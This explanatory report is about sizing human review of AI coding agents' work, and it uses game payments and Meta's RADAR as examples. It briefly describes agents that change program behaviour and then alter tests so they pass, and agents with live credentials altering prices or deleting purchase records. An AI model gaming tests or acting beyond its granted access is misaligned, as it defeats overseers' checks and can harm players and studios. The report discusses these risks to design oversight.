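# How much to check AI-written software: low-stakes tasks and in-game payments

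## What AI coding agents do and what checking their work involves

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes to software with limited human supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Earlier AI coding assistants suggested the next line or completed a function while a programmer typed. An agent takes a written instruction and carries out the whole task, and a programmer can run several agents at once. One might fix a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code, as Kumari describes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

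Someone still has to check that an agent's work does what it should. Any such check is called verification, whether it is an automated test, code review by a colleague, a trial purchase, or monitoring of the live service after release. Verification takes time, and agents submit far more work than programmers used to. Few teams can check all of it with equal care, so they have to decide which work can be released with little human attention and which needs a lot.

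### One change, from request to live game

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mobile game sells gems, its premium currency (in-game money that players buy with real money). A designer wants to double the gems that players get on their first purchase, for one weekend only. She describes the change in two sentences and gives them to an agent.

The agent searches the codebase, which is all of the game's code, for the relevant parts. In this case, they are the shop screen and the server program that adds gems to an account. The agent edits both, runs some tests, and submits the result as a single proposed edit to the codebase, called a change. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many teams keep their code, calls this a pull request, while Meta calls it a diff.

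Automated tests come next. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one. A test for this offer might buy a pack on a fresh account and confirm that twice the usual gems arrive. The agent can run such tests as it works, and submitting the change starts another round on the team's own systems, a practice called continuous integration. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* lists typical steps: a search for leftover to-do notes, a check on the code's layout, and tests that old features still work and that the new code works with outside services. These checks take little time or effort, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A test can also contain the same error as the code. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, warns in the essay *Agentic Code Review* of agents that change how a program behaves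 and then "fix" the test to match.

The next step is review, which means reading a change and deciding whether to accept it. A person, an AI system, or both in turn can do this. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, with trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. Later teams dropped the meetings to work faster. By the 2010s, a colleague typically read the change in a web page, responded within hours or a day, and had to approve it before it could go further. Reviewers look for defects and consider whether the change is a good idea. They also learn how the system works by reading others' changes.

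A reviewer who knows shops might ask how the gem offer handles refunds. If the code ignores refunded purchases, a player who buys the pack, gets a refund and buys it again is treated as a first-time buyer and receives the bonus twice. The designer's instruction did not mention refunds and no test covers them, so the code passes every automated check. Osmani thinks this is the kind of problem AI reviewers are least likely to catch, because a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. This is one practitioner's judgement, but the reasoning is plausible.

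Once the reviewer approves the change, the team merges it into the main codebase, which everyone else builds on. Players get the new code only at release, when the team puts it on the live servers or sends a new version of the app to the stores. Many teams use a staged release, giving the change to a small share of players first and then to more if nothing goes wrong.

After release, the team monitors the live game's error rates, purchases per hour and, in a careful studio, the number of gems granted for each dollar received. If players discover the refund trick, that last number rises. The team now has a production incident, a failure in the live service caused by a change. The usual first remedy is a revert, which undoes the merged change. This may take minutes on a server, but it can take days on players' phones because a new version has to pass through the app stores and players have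 to install it. A revert also restores only the code. Players still have the extra gems or have already spent them, so the studio must choose between absorbing the loss and taking back the gems or what players bought with them.

### Code and actions

In two sentences, the designer delegated more than writing code. Anyone on the team can read the change the agent submitted, run it on a test machine and compare it with the previous version before players see it. But to produce that change, the agent also ran commands, and it may have installed a software package, opened a database or called the payment provider's systems. If it had the password to the live server, it could have altered a price or deleted purchase records while getting a test to pass, and the submitted change would look exactly the same.

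Review is therefore the wrong tool for checking an agent's actions, because a reviewer sees only the finished text. The team can instead limit what the agent can reach, require a person's approval for dangerous commands, and keep a command log that the agent cannot edit. Limits on access are probably the most dependable of these checks, because they work before any damage is done and do not rely on someone paying attention.

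Such actions already reach into payments. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, writes for the payment company Stripe, where he leads the product in question. He reports that agents make 70% of the requests for Stripe's programming resources that come through its command-line tool. Stripe Projects lets an agent set up services from 49 providers, including hosting, databases and billing, "without a human clicking through a dashboard". The company has added controls to match:

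- separate credentials for development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the service) and production (the live service);
- a spending cap for each provider;
- the development environment as the agent's default.

Banna claims that an agent that departs from its instructions will leave the live service alone. This is a vendor's promise about its own product, and it holds only while nobody gives the agent the production credentials.

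In games, an agent can often get the same result by changing code or by acting directly on the live system. Many studios keep prices, offers and reward rates in settings on a server so that they can adjust them without a new release, and the double-gem weekend might be a single line in those settings. If the agent edits a settings file in the codebase, tests run, a colleague can read the edit, and the team can revert it. If the agent alters the same value through the studio's live control panel, players see the same offer, but there is no code change to review or revert. A studio that wants its reviewers to see such edits has to block agents from making them through the control panel.

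### How much code AI now writes

Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report, puts the September number at about 110 million. In a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains between May and July 2026, nine in ten professional developers used coding agents at work at least once a week, according to Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*.

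Several companies publish self-reported figures for the share of their code that AI writes. The newest comes from Yandex, the Russian technology company, which told the news agency TASS that AI helped write 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026 (Sostav, *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*). Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Its figure for May was over 80% of merged code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Google's latest figure, for April 2026, is 75% of new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

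These numbers measure different things. Yandex counts lines made with AI's help, a looser standard than lines written by AI. Anthropic does not define a "contribution", and it does not state how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. The company also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its metrics. The choice of definition can change the figure substantially. When Anthropic's chief executive made an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged lines was closer to 50%, and that only a count of all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would come near 90%. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. It seems safe to conclude that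 AI now helps write most new code at some large technology companies, and a considerable but unknown share elsewhere.

### Why checking has not become cheaper at the same rate

Code review used to keep pace with writing because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. Osmani argues that agents have reversed this because an agent produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

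Reading the code has also become harder. When a colleague writes a change, the reviewer can ask why it looks as it does. An agent works through alternatives too, but most tools discard that reasoning once the change is ready, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He thinks better tools can fix much of this, for instance by attaching a note to each change about what the agent intended and what it ruled out. Kamalı and colleagues cite research finding that AI assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but that contributions written by AI need more rounds of review than those written by people.

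The largest body of evidence here comes from two Harvard researchers, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed work records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports their results second-hand. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and the number of submitted changes by 23%. The average time from submission to merge rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for more work nearly doubled. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change.

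In GitHub's own data, agent-started pull requests have become slightly more likely than others to merge within two weeks (90% against about 86% in September 2026, according to @IT), having been slightly less likely in February. This can be consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding because they studied companies, most of which presumably have colleagues to consult and customers to lose. GitHub's data include one-person projects, where the owner can approve an agent's work at once, and about 55% of commits (saved sets of edits) since June went to new repositories. A fast merge is also no evidence that anybody read the change. Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers, found that merges with no review rose by 31% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani, who relays the number, cautions that Faros sells products in this market. He thinks reviews were skipped because reviewers could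 not keep up, not because any team decided to stop reviewing.

Better agents may relieve some of the pressure. In October 2026 Google reported that teams using its newest model shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If that means 30% fewer errors per line, the extra code cancels most of the gain. The teams would still face about 95% of the errors they had before (1.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95), spread through 35% more code.

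Practitioners agree that software needs closer checking when mistakes would do more harm. Nadia Rinsky of JetBrains told Gulf News that developers may hand over more of an early prototype, while software behind a critical service could need a person to review every change closely. Osmani would give a change to a configuration file an automatic layout check and a quick look. For a change to payments, he would use tests, two different AI reviewers, a human reviewer who owns that system, and a security check.

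### Why in-game payments are a good test case

A single game contains work from both ends of that range. On the same day, an agent may change the colour of a hat and the code that charges for it, in the same codebase and with the same colleagues available to review both changes. A wrong colour means some players see an ugly hat until the next update, while an error in the payment code may charge players for nothing, give goods away, or force the studio to issue refunds. Since the team and its tools are the same, any difference in how much checking the two changes deserve must come from the work itself.

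Simple rules about how much to check can also fail in games. Osmani's advice to glance at a configuration file is sensible for most software, but in a game that file may hold the price of a gem pack. A change inside the shop, meanwhile, may only move a picture. A team that sorts changes by file type or folder will check the first too little and the second too much.

A studio can often count payment faults. Each purchase passes through an app store or payment provider as well as the game's own server, and both keep records, so the studio can compare what players paid for with what they received. Using two systems also makes some faults hard to see in review, because each system can work correctly by itself while the handover between them fails.

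## Sorting tasks by what an error would cost

A hat's colour and the price of a gem pack are easy to sort. Most of the work a studio gives its agents falls between the two, and someone has to decide, usually in a minute or two, how much checking each task needs. Five questions are enough for most tasks. The answers are also used in a short calculation of whether a particular check is worth doing.

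### Five questions to ask of a task

Osmani thinks that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", the extent of the damage if it fails. In a game with a shop, an estimate of that damage should count everyone's losses, including the players'. If a fault charges 10,000 players $5 too much, they lose $50,000 while the studio's revenue rises, so a team that watches only its own revenue will see an improvement. The studio will pay for the fault later in refunds and lost business.

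The next factor is the chance of an error. The team can best estimate this from its own history, by counting how many of the last few hundred changes of this kind led to a revert or a production incident. Large changes, unfamiliar code and vague instructions make errors more likely. Meta calculates a risk score for each change, but a small studio will usually have to rely on a rough estimate.

An error that is noticed quickly does less harm than one that stays hidden. If the shop screen crashes, players complain within minutes. An error that gives players too many gems can last much longer than one that gives them too few, because players mostly don't report extra gems.

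The team should then ask whether it could undo the damage. If a fault only draws something wrongly on the screen, reverting the code is enough. But a revert restores only the code, and the faulty version may already have overwritten saved games, sent a message to every player, or put duplicated items into a market where other players bought them in good faith.

The last question is how well a check could find the error and how much time it would take. Anyone who looks at a screenshot can see a misspelt banner, but even a careful reader of the code may miss a payment fault that appears only when two requests arrive at the same moment. The time includes both the reviewer's work and the delay while the change waits.

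### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that a change contains a harmful error and L the loss that the error would cause. Without any check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that catches a share d of such errors removes that share of the expected loss. If the check costs c, including delay, it pays when

p × d × L > c

This assumes that fixing an error before release costs little and that the check itself does no damage.

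L depends partly on how long the fault runs. Let r be the loss per day, t the number of days until somebody discovers the fault and stops it, and u the loss that the team cannot recover however fast it acts, such as deleted records with no backup. Then

L = (r × t) + u

A task is low-stakes when r and u are small and t is short. Two examples with invented numbers show how much the stakes can differ between tasks in the same shop.

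| | Store banner text | Code that grants purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (p) | 5% | 2% |
| Loss if the error reaches players (L) | $50 | $80,000 |
| Share of errors that review catches (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of review (c) | $40 | $150 |
| Average loss that review prevents (p × d × L) | $1.25 | $800 |

Reviewing the banner would cost the studio $40 and save $1.25. Even if every banner contained an error, review would save only $25 each time. Reviewing the purchase code saves more than five times what it costs, so the code deserves more attention than the banner, even though the agent is more likely to get the banner wrong.

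Suppose the $80,000 consists of $10,000 a day for five days and $30,000 that the studio cannot recover. An alarm that reveals the fault after one day cuts L to $40,000, so review now saves $400. Review is still worth its cost, but it saves half as much as it would without the alarm. The alarm does not reduce the $30,000 loss, so faults that destroy something at once need checks before release.

Review can lose more money than it saves when it delays an urgent repair. If the purchase fault is already live and an agent has written a repair, waiting overnight for a reviewer loses about another $5,000, far more than the $800 that review would save. It is usually better to take the faulty pack off sale, which stops the loss and leaves time to review the repair.

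### What better models change

Reviewing the purchase code saves more than it costs until p falls below c ÷ (d × L), which is $150 ÷ $40,000, or 0.375%. That is less than a fifth of the agent's current 2% rate of harmful errors. A 30% reduction, the size that Google reported for its newest model in October 2026, would bring p down to 1.4%, and review would still save an expected $560, before subtracting its $150 cost. A better model would not change the decision for the banner, because human review already costs more than it saves there.

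L and d can also change as p falls. If the game becomes twice as popular and L doubles, the break-even point halves to about 0.19%, so the code must be better before the team can justify skipping review. Better models may also remove the obvious errors first and leave those that reviewers find hardest, which would lower d. With p at 1% and d at 20%, review of the purchase code would save $160, barely more than its cost. A team that sees fewer errors should therefore also check whether its reviewers still catch the ones that remain.

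Models can also make checks cheaper. If an AI reviewer costs 50 cents per change and catches half of the banner errors, it saves more than it costs even for banners, provided that it raises few false alarms for people to sort through. Cheap automatic checks are worth running on nearly everything, but deciding what people should check takes more care.

### Working with poor estimates

The error rate, p, is usually the least certain number in the calculation. To be 95% confident that the purchase code's error rate is below 0.375%, a team would need about 800 such changes in a row without a harmful error. At ten changes a week, that takes about a year and a half, and by then the team will probably have switched to a different model and have to start counting again.

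Software managers faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. Boehm's *Software Risk Management* (1991) defined risk exposure as the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. At TRW, a US defence contractor, Boehm had noticed that the more successful project managers used this idea to set priorities, though most of them didn't call it risk exposure.

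His main example is the software for a $20 million satellite experiment. The developers understood the experiment well but had little experience of software. Their manager put the chance of an error that would ruin everything at 40% and had two options. Helping the team to use better methods would cost nothing extra and reduce the chance to 10%, leaving an expected loss of $2 million. Hiring an outside contractor to check the software would cost $500,000 and reduce the chance to 4%, for an expected total of $1.3 million including the fee, so the contractor was the better choice.

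Boehm then worked out how wrong the estimates could be before the choice changed. He found, among other things, that the contractor remained the better choice unless the team could get its own error rate below 6.5% or the fee rose above $1.2 million. A manager who doubts the 10% estimate then only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below 6.5%. Similarly, the studio does not need to know whether p is 1% or 3% for its purchase code, because review is worthwhile at either rate.

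In the satellite example, the contractor prevents $7.2 million of expected loss compared with doing nothing, but the gain is only $1.2 million compared with the free improvement in methods. Similarly, a studio will overestimate the value of human review if it credits review with catching errors that its automatic tests would have caught anyway.

When even rough percentages are hard to give, Boehm scored probability and loss from 0 to 10 and multiplied the scores. One satellite feature, meant to keep the software running after a fault, might have slowed the software too much. He scored the loss at 7 and the probability from 4 to 8, so the result ranged from 28, a moderate concern, to 56, the top of the list. He regarded that uncertainty as a risk in itself and planned a ten-week, $70,000 prototype to reduce it. A studio can reduce its uncertainty for less money by having an experienced programmer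 examine a few dozen agent-written purchase changes in depth and count the harmful errors.

Boehm also complained that projects often gave all errors equal weight and so put too much testing effort into trivial ones. Agents make this mistake easier to make, because they can write large numbers of tests for the parts of a game that are easiest to test.

### Losses that a studio could not survive

A 20% chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20 million have the same expected loss, $2,000. They may be nearly equivalent for a large publisher, which makes so many changes that gains and losses average out. A studio with $5 million in the bank could absorb a $10,000 loss many times over, but a $20 million loss would close it. The one-in-10,000 figure is also close to a guess, since no studio has enough history to measure it.

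Aviation has long decided how much to check software without considering how likely it is to fail. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which covers the previous edition, says the aim is confidence in proportion to how much safe flight depends on the software. It places fly-by-wire controls at level A, fuel management at B and the flight data recorder at D. The US regulator's guidance, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), tells developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so they cannot skip any by arguing that their code is probably fine.

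Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* lists 62 objectives for level C, 69 for level B and 71 for level A. The number that require independence rises much more steeply, from 5 at level C to 18 at B and 30 at A, though other sources give somewhat different figures. Independence means that the person who verifies a piece of work cannot be the person who wrote it.

Game studios can follow aviation's principle of checking most heavily where an error would do the most harm, even though faults in a game shop are less dangerous and few studios could afford aviation's paperwork. A studio can list the few kinds of change that might put it out of business, such as one that deletes purchase records or alters every player's account, and give those the heaviest checking however unlikely an error seems.

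### Checks that miss the same errors

Aviation's emphasis on independence points to another weakness in the calculation. Suppose one reviewer catches half of the errors in the purchase code, and the studio adds a second, equally good reviewer for $150. If the two tend to miss different errors, the second catches half of those the first missed, or a quarter of all errors, which saves $400 before the cost of the review. If they miss the same errors, the second review saves nothing. It pays for itself only if the additional errors it catches make up at least 9.4% of all harmful errors.

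The overlap is likely to be large when the same person directs the agent and reviews its work. Greiler notes in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that this person framed the task and took part in the important decisions, and must then judge whether the assumptions behind them hold. If she misread the designer's request for the gem offer, the agent will have followed her misreading, and her review will confirm it. The same concern applies to an AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent, so a review is most useful when the reviewer had no part in the original work.

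Greiler, who runs workshops on code review, has built a model around these concerns. Greiler, in *SCOPE*, gives the full name as Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation. The team meets before any code exists, looks at the ticket or specification, and writes down in an oversight record how much checking the change will get. Up to three further stages follow:

- Agent Review, in which language models and automatic checks inspect the code and may also repair it;
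- Developer Review, by the person who directed the agent;
- Independent Review, by other team members, who should look for what the developer could not see and avoid repeating the same checks.

A low-risk change that everyone understands might need only the initial meeting and Agent Review. The team can revise the record at each stage, which matters because an agent sometimes edits files nobody expected it to touch.

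SCOPE sorts changes by risk and by how much shared understanding or coordination they require, which Greiler calls alignment need. Suppose an agent renames the game's currencies throughout the code. The tests pass and players notice nothing, so L is close to zero and the expected-loss rule gives no reason for review. But every programmer on the team will work with those names for years, so a short discussion beforehand is worth the time.

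The evidence for SCOPE is still thin. In a first evaluation, several teams identified many changes for which two or three stages seemed sufficient, but this was the teams' judgement, and Greiler does not report how many errors got through. The model is also still changing. *Why the Traditional Code Review Model Is Under Strain* (Greiler, 2026) described three stages, without the initial meeting. SCOPE's most useful feature for a studio is probably that a team sets the level of checking in advance, which makes it less tempting to lower that level when a deadline is close.

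### Where developers draw the line themselves

If the team does not set a level of checking, each developer decides alone. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how developers make that decision. They asked 448 professional developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They then placed 1,535 answers on a five-level scale:

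1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer objects.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Three language models from different companies did the sorting using fixed rules. Two researchers re-coded a sample, and their results closely matched the models'. The median answer was level 3, and 74% of answers were at that level or below. Another 10% were for an optional veto, and 16% were for full automation.

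Some differences between kinds of work fit the sorting questions. Compared with writing code, developers accepted more AI autonomy for testing, review and security work (the odds of a higher level were 1.67 times as high) and less for design and planning (0.42 times as high). Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that testing already has verification built in, while developers saw design mistakes as hard to reverse.

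Other results fit less well. How important developers considered a task did not predict how much autonomy they would accept. Feeling accountable for the outcome made them less willing to let AI produce the work at all, but had no clear effect on whether they would give up final approval. They were more willing to give up final approval on mentally demanding tasks, with the odds rising by 20% for each standard deviation in demand. Agents are presumably also more likely to make mistakes on these tasks, so some developers may be dropping the check where it would catch the most errors.

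Most of the variation had little to do with the task. Everything the researchers measured explained about 7% of it, and other differences between individual developers explained a further 42%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 203 users of coding agents, likewise found that autonomy varied more between developers than between activities. In a studio without an agreed policy, the same change to in-game purchases might therefore get a careful approval or none, depending on who picked up the ticket.

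The Microsoft results describe what developers said they wanted at one company that strongly encourages AI use. About 15% of those invited responded, and the researchers dropped 412 people who left the written questions blank or nearly blank, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Even so, developers elsewhere are unlikely to all draw the line in the same place.

### When nobody needs to read the code

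Even high-stakes code does not always need a human to read it. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program whose code he rarely reviews even though a security decision depends on it. It is part of Netclaw, an AI assistant he develops that asks its user before running commands on a computer, unless they match patterns the user has already approved. ShellSyntaxTree breaks each command into its parts so that Netclaw can compare it with those patterns. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never approved. Thousands of installations depend on ShellSyntaxTree, and when he wrote, Stannard had left OpenAI's Codex working on it unattended for two and a half days.

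Stannard gives three reasons for trusting the result. First, the component only works out how a command is built and does not judge whether the command is safe. When a command is too complex to analyse, it stops and warns Netclaw. Second, he can check it quickly. He collected thousands of real commands from Netclaw's logs, wrote more for Microsoft's PowerShell, and runs them all against the expected results in under a minute after every change. Third, he owns the program that uses the component, so he finds failures within a day or two and adds them to the collection. He spends his own time on the specification and the examples.

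The expected-loss rule supports him if the automatic checks are strong enough. If they catch 95% of the harmful errors in the purchase code before a person sees it, the chance that an error remains is 0.1%. With $80,000 at stake, a reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors saves $40 on average but costs $150, so reading the code is no longer worth the money.

It is hard to know whether the figure really is 95%. Stannard's collection comes mostly from commands that AI assistants ran in normal use, so it gives little assurance about attackers, who would try to write a command that appears in nobody's logs. His quick feedback also improves only the next version. If Netclaw wrongly approves a command that deletes a user's files, adding that command to the collection does not restore them. He does not say how often wrong approvals happen, so his account shows that the approach is workable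 but not how safe it is.

Stannard's argument holds best when the team can state the right answer for every input that matters, the automatic checks cover both ordinary and hostile inputs, and the program defaults to a safe action when it can't determine the right one. Part of a game's shop may meet these conditions. For example, a function that takes a pack and a current offer and returns a number of gems has a limited set of inputs, so a team can check every combination. The code that communicates with the app store is much harder to test this way, because it depends on another company's system and on messages that may arrive late or twice. Stannard himself calls end-user applications "a different animal" because they hold user data and secrets and connect to outside systems. He advises people to read most of the code that language models write.

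### Levels of checking for common tasks

The table sorts typical tasks into three levels of checking. At the light level, the change goes through automatic tests and an AI review, and the team releases it without a person reading the code. At the standard level, a colleague also reads and approves the code. The heavy level adds a second reviewer who had no part in the work, approval from the person responsible for the system, a realistic trial such as a test purchase, and a staged release with close monitoring. The placements are judgements based on the five questions, and a studio with better tests or larger sums at stake could reasonably move some tasks to a different level.

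| Task | What decides the level | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hat colour, sound effect or animation | An error is obvious and costs almost nothing | Light |
| Store banner text without a price or promise | Somebody can correct it in minutes | Light |
| Moving a picture on the shop screen | A screenshot shows the result, and the purchase code stays the same | Light |
| Internal tool with no access to live data | Colleagues notice faults and can wait for a repair | Light |
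| New enemy or level | Players notice faults quickly, but a repair may have to wait for the app stores | Light, plus a playtest |
| Banner that states a price, discount or end date | Players may buy on terms that the studio did not intend | Standard |
| Reward rates in the server settings | Extra currency builds up unnoticed, and players spend it | Standard, plus an alarm on currency granted |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | The risk depends on what the code controls | The level for the code involved |
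| Price of a gem pack | One wrong digit affects every buyer at once | Heavy, though a one-line edit takes little time to check |
| Format of saved games | An error can destroy progress, and a revert does not restore it | Heavy, plus a tested backup |
| Code that grants purchases or handles refunds | Losses grow daily, and some errors stay hidden | Heavy |
| Deleting or rewriting purchase records | The studio may be unable to recover what it loses | Heavy, however unlikely an error seems, plus a tested backup |

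## Work that can ship with little human review

At the light level of checking, nobody reads the code before release. Several companies already handle a large share of their changes this way. The most detailed public account is *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that reviews changes and merges those that pass all its filters.

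Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Over one year, the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in lines of code. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes per month, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. Each developer was therefore probably producing about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

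### How RADAR decides what to merge

RADAR first identifies where a change came from, because the review rules depend on the source. Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. If fixed rules determine every edit, engineers approve the codemod once and RADAR merges its changes without an AI review of each. If a language model writes the edits, RADAR checks every change.

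It also checks every change from RACER, Meta's AI coding agent for routine upkeep. Engineers direct RACER through runbooks, which are prompts written in advance for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

RADAR then excludes open-source code, code that needs an additional review under other rules, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). It excludes these changes even when their risk score is low. SOX, a 2002 US law, requires listed companies to keep controls over their financial reporting, so it covers software that feeds data into their accounts.

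Payment code usually records revenue, so at a listed company much of it is likely to fall under SOX. Meta's results therefore provide no evidence that this code can skip human review. A studio that copied RADAR would also need to exclude more code, because SOX protects investors rather than players. For example, code that sets drop rates (the chance that a random draw gives a particular item) might fall outside SOX even when players pay for each draw.

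Changes that survive the exclusions get a risk score from a machine-learning model, which predicts how likely a change is to do harm, chiefly by causing a production incident. RADAR compares the score with a percentile threshold:

- At the 5th percentile, only the safest 5% of changes can continue. This is the default for changes written by people.
- At the 20th percentile, the safest 20% can continue. This applies to automated sources that are not on an approved list.
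- At the 50th percentile, the safest half can continue. This applies to approved runbooks with strong safety records.

People probably face the strictest threshold because a person may submit almost anything, while a runbook repeats one narrow job. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for automated sources so far that the AI review does most of the screening. Because a percentile only ranks changes against each other, the safest half would still pass if all of a company's changes became riskier and it recalculated the ranks.

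The AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe or risky category. Safe edits include removing unused code, reformatting, adding tests, updating documentation, and reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Risk signals include a likely bug, a large structural change, slower performance, an exposed password, or code that would take a person a lot of effort to review. RADAR approves a change only if every edit is in a safe category and the AI reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and it sends any change with a risk signal to a person.

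The 8 is the model's own rating, not an 80% chance that the code is correct. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with that rating are faulty. A game studio should also look closely at updates to static resources, which are one of the safe categories. Static resources are files, such as images and text, that a program loads without altering, and in some games a price table could look like one.

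Automatic tests are another filter. RACER builds and tests its code in an isolated environment and tries again if something fails, while changes written by people need acceptable results from continuous integration. Adams and colleagues say little about what the tests cover. An approved change from an automated source then waits for a set period before it merges. A person can still reject it during that time, so the delay helps only if someone looks at the change.

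For changes written by people, RADAR can allow a merge if a colleague reads the code afterwards. It can waive that later review too, under stricter criteria. The author must normally belong to a team with an on-call rota, so that somebody is responsible if the code fails.

### Earning lighter review

Changes from a RACER runbook can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by reviewers, and merged enough changes for its record to be informative. RADAR evaluates each runbook separately, so it can treat two runbooks that make identical edits differently if one has a history of reverts.

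RADAR also caps how many changes a runbook can merge each day, from 10 when starting cautiously to 2,000 once the runbook is proven. The cap limits how far a fault can spread before anyone notices. A permanent denylist blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

Small studios can use the same idea. Under the 95% confidence calculation used earlier, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n after n changes without a harmful error. A studio that merges 20 cosmetic changes a week would have about 170 after 60 days. If none caused a harmful error, the rate is probably below 1.8%. If a cosmetic error costs $50, the expected loss is less than $1 per change, so the studio can safely stop reviewing cosmetic changes. With the $80,000 loss assumed earlier for purchase code, the same record would still allow an expected loss of up to about $1,400 per change.

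A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a fault, so a source that sets drop rates wrongly could look safe for weeks. Until the studio has an alarm that would reveal hidden faults, it should not reduce review of changes that could contain them. For other kinds of changes, a person can read a small random sample of those that skipped review, so the record doesn't depend entirely on complaints.

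### What happened to the changes

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, about 62%. Compared with other changes, the ones it reviewed were reverted at one third of the rate and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

These ratios do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because selection alone can produce a large gap. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people, including the hardest work in the company. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then have an incident rate less than one thirteenth that of the flagged ones, before anybody had reviewed either group.

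Meta's counting method may also make the results look better than they are. The rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it did not merge. If none of those ever merged, they could not have caused an incident or been reverted, and the rates for merged changes alone would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then still be only roughly half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirtieth.

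Adams and colleagues also conclude that relaxing a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile did no harm. They give RADAR's approval rate after the change, 60.31%, but not the rate before it, and they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so readers cannot check this conclusion.

The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the claim may mean that changes with human review took 330% longer. In that case, the reduction was about 77%.

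The most useful evidence on whether human review would have helped is a footnote reporting that experts examined all the incidents by hand and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Presumably this means that a reviewer would not have caught any of them, so human review of those changes would have taken time without preventing any incidents. But these judgements were made afterwards at the company that built the system, and Adams and colleagues do not say how many incidents there were. They also acknowledge that teams sometimes fix a fault without recording an incident.

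A fairer test, which Meta did not run, would randomly assign human review to some of the changes that qualify for lighter checking.

### Approval rules at other companies

The web-hosting company Vercel came closer to such a test. In Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a language model labels each change as high or low risk, and only high-risk changes need a person's approval. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review led to a revert, compared with two of the 513 that a person reviewed anyway. This is reasonable evidence that skipping review did little harm. It isn't evidence that review did harm, because if review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. However, the developers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and may have picked those they were less sure about.

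Vercel puts payments in the high-risk group. So does Assembled, which sells customer-support software. In *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), its co-founder Wang rules out automatic approval for billing, authentication and permissions. At the backup company Rewind, people went through the rules for each codebase and listed the files that always need a human reviewer (North, *Review is the bottleneck now*, 2026).

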